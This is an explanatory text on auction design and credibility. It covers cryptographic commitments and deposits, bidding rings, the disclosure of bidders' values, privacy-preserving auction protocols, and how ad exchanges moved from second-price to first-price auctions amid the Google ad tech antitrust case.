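*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that the first-price auction is no longer credible if bidders don't know what the item is worth to the seller. Suppose the same seller has two bidders and A bids 6. The seller then tells B that the reserve price is 8, which an honest seller would choose if the item were worth 6 to it. If B's value is 9, B bids about 8.06 instead of 5.89. If B's value is below 8, B stays out and the seller still has A's bid. The paper proves that no sealed-bid format is both credible and optimal when bidders don't know the seller's value.

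### Commitments in place of trust

Cryptography can stop an auctioneer from choosing a false bid after reading the real ones. Each bidder first publishes a commitment, a coded version of its bid that nobody can read and that the bidder cannot later change. Once all the commitments are public, the bidders reveal their bids, and anyone can check them against the commitments and work out the price.

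The auctioneer can still bid under false names. Suppose it commits to bids of 9.9 and 12, and A and B then reveal bids of 10 and 7. If the auctioneer reveals 9.9 and keeps 12 secret, it sells to A for 9.9 instead of 7 and gains 2.9. To prevent this, every bidder pays a deposit for each bid and loses it if they don't reveal that bid. A deposit of 5 would turn the gain into a loss of 2.1.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) calls this procedure a deferred-revelation auction and reports that it is credible, makes truthful bidding best and earns the seller the maximum revenue, provided that very high values are rare enough. This is consistent with Akbarpour and Li's result because bidders act twice. The first version used a blockchain that nobody could censor, while a later one needs only a public channel on which everyone sees the same messages.

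A commitment doesn't prove that the bidders are separate people, so the deposit is essential. The commitment also doesn't stop real bidders from colluding.

### Bidding rings

Suppose bidders A, B and C value the item at 10, 7 and 4, and agree that A should win. A bids 10 and the others bid zero, so A pays nothing instead of 7. This is one of the low-revenue equilibria described earlier. B and C can't gain by breaking the agreement, because they would have to pay 10 to win, which is more than the item is worth to either of them.

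A first-price ring is easier to break. A must bid very low, say 0.01, to gain from the agreement. B can then bid 0.02, win the item and earn 6.98. A could prevent this by bidding 7, but that is more than the 6.67 it would have bid without a ring. So the members need some other way to enforce the agreement, such as threatening to exclude anyone who cheats from later deals.

A bidding ring in a second-price auction still has to find out which member values the item most and divide the gain among its members. It could hold its own auction beforehand, but it would then face the same problem as any group without a seller, which Cavallo's rebates only partly solve.

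A ring that includes only some of the bidders saves money only if its members have the two highest values. For two members among ten similar bidders, the chance of this is one in 45. If A and B form a ring without C, A pays 4.

The seller can limit its losses to a ring by setting a reserve price. In the example where all three bidders join the ring, a reserve of 6 reduces the ring's saving from 7 to 1. Sellers of art and wine often hide the winner's name, and Akbarpour and Li mention that this may encourage ring members to cheat on each other. Hiding the name helps less under the second-price rule, because a member gains nothing by cheating in secret. A ring can start with the first sale. Learning programs can produce similarly low prices without any agreement, but whether they do depends on how they learn.

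### Why a bidder may want to hide its value

An auctioneer who receives a truthful bid learns exactly how much the item is worth to the bidder. If A bids 10 today, a seller with a similar item tomorrow can set a reserve price of 9.90. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in each auction taken alone, but A may prefer to accept a lower expected payoff today to keep tomorrow's price down.

Other people can use the information too. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, considered a winner that must later negotiate with subcontractors or a trade union. If the winner bid 10 and paid 7, the subcontractors or union know that it expects to gain 3, and they can ask for a share.

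Suppose these third parties take a fraction s of the difference between the winner's bid and the price. In total, the winner then pays s times its own bid plus (1 − s) times the highest rival bid. It would pay the same on average if the auctioneer cheated with probability s, so the earlier formula applies with s in place of q. With two bidders and s = 1/2, each bids two thirds of its value. The seller's average revenue falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the third parties receive the remaining 1/9. The bidders earn the same on average as before, so the seller bears the whole cost of the disclosure in this example.

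First-price bids also reveal information about bidders' values. Someone who knows that both bidders bid half their value can double the winning bid to find the winner's value. But this requires knowing how far bidders shade their bids below their values, which is less certain outside a textbook example.

An ascending auction does not reveal the winner's value. The price stops rising at 7, when B drops out, so nobody else learns whether A would have paid 8 or 50.

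### Can bidders do without an auctioneer?

If bidders could compute the result among themselves, they wouldn't have to show their bids to anyone. Brandt and Sandholm (2008), in *On the Existence of Unconditionally Privacy-Preserving Auction Protocols*, asked whether they could do so by exchanging messages that reveal only the winner and the price. They proved that this is impossible for a second-price auction with more than two bidders under three conditions:

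- There is no trusted third party.
- Privacy must not depend on some calculation being too hard for an eavesdropper.
- Privacy must hold however many of the bidders pool what they have seen.

The result holds even if the messages may reveal who made the second-highest bid.

With two bidders, a rising price reveals nothing beyond the result. The loser reveals its bid by leaving, but that bid is the price, which everyone learns anyway. With three bidders, C reveals its bid by leaving at 4, and the result does not include that bid. This example shows only why a rising price fails, while Brandt and Sandholm's proof covers every possible exchange of messages.

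A first-price auction can meet all three conditions, since bidders can run it as a Dutch auction. However, this may take a million steps if there are a million possible prices, and Brandt and Sandholm proved that there is no substantially faster way.

A private second-price auction is possible if we drop one of the theorem's conditions. Bidders can rely on ordinary encryption, as they do when they bank online, which is secure as long as certain calculations remain hard. Or they can assume that more than half of them will not pool their information. The theorem rules out perfect secrecy only when no such assumptions are made.

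### Why is the rule rare?

Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn argued that second-price sealed-bid auctions are rare because bidders fear that the auctioneer will cheat and that their bids will be disclosed to third parties. Both concerns apply to the sale of a single item. Rothkopf's later list of thirteen objections and most of Ausubel and Milgrom's criticisms concern the VCG mechanism, and several of them disappear when only one item is for sale.

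For example, losing bidders in a VCG auction can sometimes win by raising their bids together. Suppose that in the earlier two-licence example, bidders 2 and 3 each value a single licence at only $0.5 billion. Bidder 1, who values the pair at $2 billion, should then win. But if bidders 2 and 3 still bid $2 billion each, they get one licence each and pay nothing, as before. A single company could do the same by entering under two names. In a single-item auction, however, losing bidders who outbid A have to pay A's bid, and bidding under a second name can only raise the price.

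| Objection | One item | VCG with several items |
|---|---|---|
| The auctioneer can invent bids | Yes | Yes |
| Truthful bids reveal values | Yes | Yes |
| An extra bidder can lower revenue | No | Yes |
| Losing bidders can win cheaply by colluding | No | Yes |
| A bidder can gain by using two names | No | Yes |
| Bidders may have to value too many packages | No | Yes |

Fear of cheating cannot fully explain when sellers of single items use second-price auctions, since stamp dealers used them for decades and at least one dealer cheated. The dealers' reputations may have reassured customers. Collectors also had little to lose by revealing their private values, while a construction firm that has to negotiate with suppliers has more to lose. Concern about disclosure therefore fits the pattern of use rather well, but comparing two trades does not test that explanation.

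A simpler explanation is that sellers can often use an ascending auction instead. It gives the same result with private values, hides the winner's value, requires less trust and leads to fewer mistakes. On this view, only the sealed-bid form is rare. It is most useful when bidders cannot all take part at the same time or a sale must be very fast.

### How online advertising left the second-price rule

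Advertising exchanges sell the space on a web page while the page is loading. They have only milliseconds, so an ascending auction is impractical, and for years they used the second-price rule. Many switched to first-price auctions starting around 2017, and Google's exchange followed in 2019.

Distrust was one reason. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 report in the trade publication *Digiday* that some firms raised their price floors after the bids had arrived. If the bids are 10 and 7, setting a floor of 9.50 at that point raises the price from 7 to 9.50. Neither the advertiser nor the website had enough data to notice this unless they compared records. Under the first-price rule, the winner pays 10 with or without that floor, so adding it earns nothing extra.

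The other reason was that websites began to ask several exchanges for offers at once, a practice known as header bidding. Suppose one exchange receives bids of 10 and 4, and another receives 7 and 6. If each runs a second-price auction and passes its price on to the website, the offers are 4 and 6. The second exchange wins, and the space goes to an advertiser who values it at 7 instead of 10. If both exchanges pass on their highest bids, and advertisers bid below their values by similar proportions, the advertiser who values the space at 10 wins.

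The same chain of auctions was part of the US government's case against Google. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that websites use to manage their advertising space. It also found that Google had unlawfully tied together its products in the two markets, AdX and DFP. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists policies the ruling covered. "First Look" let AdX buy space before rival exchanges could compete for it. "Last Look" let AdX see the best rival offer before making its own. "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals.

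Last Look was valuable to AdX because competition between exchanges worked like a first-price auction. If a rival offered 6, AdX could win by offering slightly more, even if the rival's advertiser would have paid 8. In a single second-price auction with private values, Last Look would have been worth nothing, because a truthful bid is best whatever the highest competing bid m. Last Look favoured one bidder over others, which is different from inventing a second-highest bid. The court's ruling concerned monopoly and tying.

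In September 2026 the judge ordered Google to change its advertising business but did not break it up (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). The Department of Justice (2026) had asked for a breakup but still called the result "substantial relief". It said the court had banned Google from favoring itself in bidding and required it to share data with rivals, and that Google had agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work.

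Disclosing the rules would not be enough to make an auction credible, because in Akbarpour and Li's model bidders already know the rules and still cannot tell whether the auctioneer has followed them in a particular sale. Credibility therefore depends largely on the shared data and on the monitor the court will appoint. Montoya considers enforcement the main uncertainty and criticises the six-year term, which is far shorter than the fifteen years the government wanted. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reports that the two sides were still arguing over the wording of the final judgment in early October. The government wanted Google to open its exchange to rivals within six months, and Google asked for twelve.
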